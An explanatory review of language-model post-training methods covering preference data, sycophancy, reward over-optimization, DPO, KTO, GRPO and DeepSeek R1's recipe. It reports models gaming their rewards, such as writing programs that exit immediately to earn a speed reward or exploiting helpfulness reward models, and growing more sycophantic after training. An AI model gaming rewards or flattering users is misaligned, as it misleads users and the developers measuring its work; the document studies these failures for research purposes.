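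Two studies from late 2026 suggest that labelers are less to blame for models' excessive agreement than many researchers had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes justified agreement from agreement with claims that call for correction. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. That gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

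When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Who does the labeling and what they are asked to judge may therefore matter more than any general human preference for flattery.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a benchmark of social sycophancy, such as validating users and accepting their framing, the base models scored 41–53%, the SFT models 75–84%, and the preference-trained models 74–88%. On another benchmark, however, SFT made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

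This is strong evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but weaker evidence about over-optimization, because these three models learned from preferences through DPO or a related loss, without a separate reward model for a policy to exploit. If their SFT examples included answers from older chat models, SFT could also have passed on habits those models learned from preferences. Sycophancy can also come from a badly chosen mix of rewards, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 (covered in a later section).

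### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right, so that, for example, answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse.

This can happen even when the reward has no errors. Suppose a base model gives its favorite answer a probability of 80% on many two-option questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the favorite averages 0.8 and the alternative 0.2. With a KL coefficient of 0.25, the best policy that applies the same probabilities to all these questions gives the favorite 98%. Its sampled answers are right 79% of the time instead of 68%, which is what labelers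 wanted. But the favorite is still right only 80% of the time, so the policy is overconfident. The reward depends only on whether the sampled answer is right, so it does not penalize this overconfidence.

Optimization can also eliminate variety. It exaggerates a small lead when labelers barely care which completion they choose, just as it did when they were divided in the stew and curry example. If they choose one of two equally likely story openings 52.5% of the time, the best policy with InstructGPT's KL coefficient uses that opening 99.3% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.25, it does so only about 60% of the time.

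In the 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues, the model ended up repeating one kind of behavior in most runs where correctness collapsed, such as writing programs that exit immediately to earn a reward for speed. These runs used several rewards at once, so they show an extreme form of the problem.

### How well the repairs work

The KL penalty was the first defense. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup it had a similar effect to stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient, which cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120. The judges preferred this model to the one trained with the usual penalty 45% of the time. On RLCD, the stronger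 penalty didn't shorten answers.

A KL penalty can also fail completely if reward errors are heavy-tailed, with enormous errors that are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Li and colleagues attribute this result to Kwa and colleagues (2024). Suppose one in 100 million of the reference model's completions has a score that is 10,000 points too high. A policy that produces such completions 1% of the time gains 100 points of average reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.13. Even a KL coefficient of 100, which is 5,000 times InstructGPT's, would subtract just 13 points. The other 99% of completions are no better than before, so true quality hardly changes. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.51, according to an inequality in the proof by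 Aouad and colleagues. Capping the reward also prevents unlimited errors, although smaller ones remain.

A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. Averaging reduces the errors that the models make independently but not the ones they share. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared. By the formula at the start of this section, half of a high score reflects true quality with one model, 62.5% with five, and never more than two-thirds with any number. Li and colleagues likewise summarize earlier experiments as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

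Another approach separates the unwanted trait from quality. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model one output for length and another for quality, and trains the policy only on the second. This addresses only length bias. Singhal and colleagues instead tried balancing how often the longer answer won in the training data. This worked very well on Stack Exchange, where the new model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD it still strongly favored length.

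Penalizing length doesn't stop over-optimization in general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods without a separate reward model follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, and that correcting for length may make the decline worse.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is chosen so that training can't make the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In an earlier experiment, such a penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The method needs a detector for agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that detector's errors too.

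The most direct repair is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If a developer splits a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k),$$

so four rounds add about $1.4\,b\,d$ to the result of one. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and didn't test either assumption. The extra term offsets only the losses that come from moving beyond the reward model's data. If labelers prefer agreeable or longer answers in every round, each new reward model will learn that preference again.

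## Losses that need no reinforcement learning (2021–2024)

Every new reward model also needs another run of reinforcement learning. PPO runs four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network) and samples completions throughout training. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers developed simpler losses that can train the policy on completions already collected and scored.

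Different losses use different parts of the same scores. To compare four methods, suppose a model writes each of the four France completions from the first section once.

| Completion | Reward | Policy gradient | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0 | Lower (−0.375) | Ignore | Lower | Lower |
| More questions | 0 | Lower (−0.375) | Ignore | Ignore | Lower |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 1 | Raise (+0.625) | Raise | Raise | Raise |
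| "Paris" | 0.5 | Raise (+0.125) | Ignore | Ignore | Raise |

The policy gradient weights each completion by its reward minus the average reward of 0.375. Rejection sampling keeps only the best completion. DPO trains on pairs of completions, and here the developer has paired the best with one of the worst. KTO trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, and here any reward of at least 0.5 counts as a thumbs-up.

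### Fine-tuning on the best of n

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) traces rejection sampling back to WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 model for answering questions with a web browser. WebGPT used best-of-n, so it had to write and score many answers to each question. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning pays that cost during training instead. Lambert gives the usual steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a reward model.
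2. Sample 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Score them all.
4. Fine-tune on the best ones with the ordinary SFT loss.

The loss for a prompt is $-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$. The reward decides which text to train on and then plays no further part.

"Best" can mean the best completion for each prompt or the best in the whole batch. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four completions each, taking the best for each prompt gives five examples with scores from 0.6 to 0.9. Selecting the top five overall gives two examples from one prompt and none from the prompt whose best completion scored only 0.6. Selection across the whole batch gives higher scores but favors easy prompts.

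Meta used only rejection sampling in the early rounds of Llama 2's preference training. In later rounds, it also ran PPO on the resulting model before sampling again. *Llama 2* describes the two methods as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt, all from the model as it stood at the start of the round, while PPO draws one answer at a time from a model updated at the previous step. For rejection sampling, Meta sampled only from its 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on that model's best answers instead of their own.

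By the formula in the previous section, even a perfect copy of best-of-32 would have a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) from the model that generated the samples. Moving further from that model takes more rounds of sampling and training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* collected 2,048 best-of-32 answers per round and found that sampling from the updated model each time needed far fewer samples than always sampling from the first model.

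When a program marks each answer right or wrong, the training target is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on the correct samples minimizes the KL divergence from this target to the policy. In principle this preserves variety, since correct answers keep their relative probabilities, but the model can overfit to the finite pool of samples.

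### What the discarded completions could teach

Rejection sampling gives the model no direct information about which mistakes to avoid. A wrong answer becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. The loss also weights the best answer equally whether it scored 0.9 against 0.2 or 0.6 against 0.5. Choosing the best completion for each prompt still means training on a poor one when all of them are poor.

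Wrong answers can also contain useful steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 19,000 answers with wrong results, taken from an open dataset of long reasoning. The fine-tuned model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version by about 32 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Training on the same number of correct answers to the same questions gave results 5–10% better still. Much of the gain presumably came from imitating another model's habits of checking its work and trying alternatives, so a model would gain less from its own failed attempts.

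Discarding wrong answers may do little harm. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), RAFT, which trains only on correct samples, matched or beat PPO and repeated rounds of DPO. The researchers also tested variants of a policy-gradient method, and the biggest improvement came from dropping prompts on which every answer was wrong. They conclude that the value of wrong answers is "more nuanced" than others had assumed, but not that wrong answers are useless.

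### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both the better and the worse answer, but needs no reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the best policy under a KL penalty, which the first section derived:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This formula turns a reward into a policy. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ turns a policy into a reward:

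$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the obstacle, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible completion. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both completions answer the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

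The final step is to put the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and maximize the probability of the labelers' choices. With $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big).$$

This is the reward-model loss from the third section with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. The policy acts as its own reward model.

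Take one pair with $\beta$ = 0.1. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin inside the sigmoid is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has gained 2 nats against the reference, making it about 7 times as likely, while the rejected one has lost 3, making it a twentieth as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. The gradient is

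$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 for this pair, and it would be close to 1 for a pair the model ranked badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight, a model can degenerate.

### How DPO goes wrong

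The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 2 nats and that of the rejected one by 7, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.47, even though the preferred answer would be about a seventh as likely as before training. The lost probability goes to completions outside the pair.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. The reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only comparison says A is better than B. Any policy that sometimes writes A and never writes B minimizes the DPO loss, even one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90%. Under the reinforcement learning objective, the KL penalty rules out C. Real networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but in a small simulation, DPO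 raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23% even though that answer appeared in none of the comparisons.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. In one experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar representations inside the network, which makes it hard to lower one answer's probability without lowering the other's. Removing those pairs largely prevented the damage. Another remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from this, but the preferred answers in its runs hadn't lost much probability.

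The margin can also grow without limit if a pair has only one label or every labeler agrees, because a larger margin then always lowers the loss. With $\beta$ = 0.1, predicting the choice with 95% confidence requires the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of about 6 trillion, and a larger shift would lower the loss further. Changing $\beta$ changes how fast this happens but doesn't stop it. When labelers disagree, the margin settles at the log odds of their choices, like the gap between a reward model's scores.

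IPO, a 2023 variant, adds one by replacing the sigmoid with a squared distance from a target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. The worked pair already has that gap, so IPO would leave it unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it.

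### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues argued that DPO is simpler than PPO and performs at least as well. They trained models of up to 6 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

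However, the PPO baseline may have been weak. For the dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues used a public PPO model and couldn't find settings at which it beat an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter base model. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO carefully, using large batches, normalized advantages and a reference model slowly updated toward the policy. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of comparisons, DPO's won 30%, and 28% were ties.

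The difference was larger for code. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments. But the two methods used different data. DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, while PPO trained it on test results for programs it wrote itself.

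Xu and colleagues' results also support the case for simplicity. On introductory problems from another coding benchmark, PPO lowered the same model's score from 38.6% to 18.0% without their improvements and raised it to 44.4% with them. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower after PPO than after SFT at all three levels of difficulty, although they say PPO beat other methods in every case.

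Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the most closely matched comparison of DPO and PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter model and used the same preference data, training DPO on it directly and PPO through a reward model. Across five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness, mostly because of one dataset. PPO-trained models also reasoned step by step far more often, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

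The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across the same five datasets, DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0, a spread nine times the difference between the algorithms. How developers combined the scores mattered about as much as the algorithm. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, forming pairs from the average of separate scores for each quality gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for a single overall score. These results make DPO a sensible choice for chat when a developer has good comparisons and little computing power, but they don't justify using it alone for code.

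### Fresh samples or a fixed dataset

DPO and PPO differ in both the loss and the source of the completions. DPO usually runs offline, on a fixed set of pairs that other models may have generated, while PPO runs online, on completions from the current policy. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the source by using the IPO loss for both the online and offline versions. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy and used a preference model to label them. That model was trained on the same human comparisons as the offline version, so neither had extra human judgments.

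At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better than offline training on all four datasets and reached a higher peak. The setup favored offline training, because the researchers pooled its results over many settings and barely tuned the online version. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two answers people preferred but worse at writing good answers.

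Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including narrower data, worse answers in the dataset and models that were too small. None accounted for the gap. Offline training did improve when the pairs were sampled from a model close to the starting policy. A model's own samples contain the mistakes it is making now, so training on them can correct mistakes that older pairs may not include.

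The samples can come from a slightly older copy of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO while varying how often they updated the copy that generated the samples. A program checked the math answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. Here are the results on Math500, a set of math problems, and Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
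|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 57.2 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new samples every update | 58.7 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 54.3 |

Updating the copy only every 100 steps worked just as well for mathematics, at 58.9, but was unstable for chat. Less frequent updates save time because many machines can generate and score samples in parallel. Once the samples were fresh, the choice of loss made little difference on mathematics. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one didn't help noticeably, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to DPO's. All of these results come from one starting model, and the chat scores may be partly due to the model exploiting the reward model's preference for length.

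These results suggest that offline data caused much of DPO's trouble in the earlier comparisons. When Xu and colleagues gave DPO new samples for several rounds, its share of safe answers rose from 71.8% to 99.9%, matching PPO, although its answers remained less helpful. The same change didn't fix DPO's problems on code. The model often failed to write any correct program, so the researchers used one from the dataset as the preferred answer. As a result, many pairs still compared a program the model hadn't written with one it had. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts for which the model produced no correct answer.

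### Learning from single ratings

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but users of a chat product usually see one answer and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (2024) introduced a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the loss for a single answer as

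$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_w\,(1 - v) & \text{for a thumbs-up,}\\ \lambda_l\, v & \text{for a thumbs-down,}\end{cases} \qquad v = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z\right),$$

where $z$ is a running baseline that reflects how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. A thumbs-up answer lowers the loss by becoming more likely relative to that baseline, and a thumbs-down answer by becoming less likely. By default, both weights are 1. The loss then treats the two labels alike, and a developer who wants the "loss aversion" in the theory has to raise $\lambda_l$.

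With the baseline at zero and $\beta$ = 0.1, the preferred answer in the worked pair has a KTO loss of 0.45 and the rejected one 0.43. If the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 nats instead of rising by 2, its loss would be 0.55. KTO therefore penalizes that fall directly, whereas in DPO a bigger fall in the rejected answer's log-probability can offset it.

The gradient for each answer is proportional to $v(1-v)$, which is greatest at $v$ = 0.5 and about 25 times smaller at $v$ = 0.01. An answer therefore has little further effect once the policy has greatly raised or lowered its probability. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also makes KTO slow to learn from good answers whose probability the policy has greatly lowered.

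KTO doesn't always help. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) describes a small project that trained a shopping agent with rejection sampling and then KTO. The agent solved 32 of 75 test problems both before and after KTO, and a run with a different $\beta$ did worse on every type of problem. The researchers went back to the pre-KTO model and continued with a version of GRPO.

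### Where these losses sit in 2025–2026

In the best-documented open recipes, DPO comes between SFT and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used this order in 2024, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes it for both the reasoning and the instruction-following versions of the Allen Institute for AI's model. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated Olmo 3's stages at 7 billion parameters, with one pass of DPO at $\beta$ = 5 followed by 450 steps of GRPO.

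Some recipes divide each log-ratio by the answer's length, so a $\beta$ of 5 in them can be less strict than 0.1 without the division. For a 200-token answer, 5 per token is the same as 0.025 on the total. *Limite 1B*, a late-2026 report on a small model, uses a $\beta$ of 5 with this division. Its developers first trained the model to imitate a stronger one, then ran DPO on about 18,000 pairs, and then alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning because long reinforcement learning runs became unstable.

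Olmo 3's preference pairs depart from the advice to use a model's own samples. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of them take the preferred answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the rejected one from a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. Nobody judges these pairs, since the larger model's answer is usually better. DPO therefore trains Olmo 3 on every consistent difference between the two Qwen3 models, whether or not it relates to quality. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo the increase. Sycophancy rose less after training only on pairs judged by a GPT model than after training only on the unjudged pairs.

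*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers can use rejection sampling after SFT or after reinforcement learning, and that they seldom document how. Some developers now skip preference training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, usually starts from a model that already follows instructions and goes straight to reinforcement learning, on the grounds that training on preferences works well for taste but poorly for correctness.

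## Rewarding answers a program can check (2024–2026)

On a mathematics question, labelers may prefer a well-written wrong answer to a clumsy right one. But if the question has a known result, a program can compare the model's answer with it, and training doesn't need a learned score. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, made such checks the last stage of an open recipe for chat models, after SFT and DPO. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the KL-penalized objective from the first section but replaces the reward model with a verifier:

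$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The other half were ordinary instructions with an added constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit. As in earlier recipes, a response with no end token received a fixed penalty, here −10.

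The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable constraints. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on MATH and IFEval and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's made the results noisier and lowered GSM8K scores. The preference data still helped, because PPO worked best when its value network started as a copy of a general reward model trained on that data.

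A model trained with a verifier can still over-optimize, because the verifier measures one skill and the reward doesn't penalize getting worse at others. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests.

### How DeepSeek built R1

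DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used checkable rewards on a much larger scale. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, in an experiment called R1-Zero. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human-written solutions would limit which strategies the model could discover.

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores. DeepSeek computed the accuracy score by comparing the model's final answer with the known one or by running the model's program on test cases. The format score depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning, because it had seen policies exploit such models during long training runs, and retraining them would have added cost and complexity.

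Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The researchers describe a sudden increase in "wait" after about step 8,000 as an "aha moment". But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may explain part of the increase.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

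1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. Run reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with an added reward for language consistency, which is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.
3. Sample answers from the resulting model, keep the correct and readable ones, and fine-tune the base model on about 600,000 of them, along with 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
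4. Run 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, adding general prompts and preference rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400.

With the language reward, the developer gave up some accuracy for readability. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing got steadily worse without the reward but not with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

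Here is how scores changed from stage to stage. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard are chat benchmarks on which a GPT-4 model compares answers.

| | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
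| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 2, which rewarded only checkable qualities, raised the AIME score by 15 points but did little for chat. Stage 4 raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points and the AIME score by less than 2. Some of the chat gain may come from training that resembled the test, since DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 made using ArenaHard's prompt format.

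DeepSeek left preference rewards until the end because the model learned to exploit them. As training on the helpfulness reward continued, the reward kept rising but performance on Codeforces fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, adds that the model's reasoning skills would have been too fragile for these rewards earlier. To limit the helpfulness model's influence, DeepSeek had it score only the final summary shown to the user, while the safety model scored both the reasoning and the summary.

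### Comparing answers within a group

DeepSeek trained both models with GRPO, which needs no value network. For each prompt, GRPO samples $G$ completions and compares them with one another. Liu and colleagues write the objective without the KL penalty as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

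where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in completion $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio from PPO.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward's scale, so Tülu's reward of 10 would produce the same advantages as a reward of 1. Subtracting the mean cancels any reward that all eight answers earn, so the format reward has no further effect once a model always uses the reasoning tags.

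DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.2 for InstructGPT, so clipping affected a good answer only once its probability had grown elevenfold. Guo and colleagues found that lower values could remove the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

### Side effects of the averages

As the first section noted, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, then in a large group the average update follows

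$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big),$$

so GRPO effectively maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. That can help the model learn a problem it has only just begun to solve. It does harm when the reference answer is wrong. If one of 16 completions happens to match a wrong reference answer, its advantage is +3.87, more than twice that of a correct answer in the worked example.

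Dividing by length favors short right answers and long wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar bias in a simpler fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained only on right ones. The division can also make training unstable. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO was unstable on a small Qwen3 base model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. GRPO was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning and whose answers varied less in length.

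Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes both divisions. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer without reducing reasoning performance. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

DAPO, a 2025 method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but averages the loss over all the tokens in a group. It also replaces prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, since they produce no update. This table compares the three methods, and its third row shows how the standard deviation changes a prompt's weight relative to an ordinary policy gradient.

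| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages with 2 of 8 correct | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| Push per token on a 4,000-token wrong answer, compared with a 1,000-token one | One quarter | Equal | Equal |
| Extra weight for a prompt with 1 of 8 correct, compared with 4 of 8 | 1.5 times | None | 1.5 times |
| Prompts with all answers right or all wrong | No update | No update | Replaced |

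DAPO also raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, because the usual limit mostly restrains rare tokens. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. The higher limit helps the model keep trying unusual continuations. Another change penalizes responses that approach the maximum length.

Averaging the loss over tokens doesn't stop length from growing. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied R1-Zero's approach to a trillion-parameter model, describes "length inertia", in which responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly. The researchers attribute this to the token-level loss, which gives long responses more total weight. Under one version of the format check, length also rose quickly while the reward stayed flat. They switched to a check that required the response to end right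 after the final tag, which prevented the model from adding useless text there.

### The average answer or the best of several

The objectives so far reward the average sample. A developer who can check answers when the model is in use may care more about whether any of $k$ samples is correct. For a success rate of $p$, the chance of that, called pass@k, is

$$1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{with derivative}\quad k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

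Suppose one model solves half of all problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. With one sample per problem, the first solves 45% on average and the second 30%. With five samples, the first solves about 50% and the second about 83%. Training for pass@5, the chance that at least one of five samples is correct, also gives more weight to difficult problems. A small improvement on a problem the model solves 10% of the time counts about 6,500 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves 90% of the time.

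Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, explain how to turn this into advantages. One method gives each answer credit for how much it raises the group's highest reward:

$$A_i = \max_j r_j - \max_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

When two of eight answers are correct, every advantage is 0, because removing any one answer still leaves a correct one. To learn from such groups, the researchers pick one correct answer at random and give it an advantage of 1 minus the fraction correct, here 0.75, and give the others 0. This makes the gradient for pass@k biased, but it produced better results on Sudoku.

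They also trained five policies together, each with its own small set of added weights, and took one sample from each. On Sudoku, at least one of the five was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for five samples from a single policy. Giving the single policy as many added weights as the five combined didn't help. The five policies specialized. In 44.0% of cases only one of them solved the puzzle, and in 6.0% all five did.

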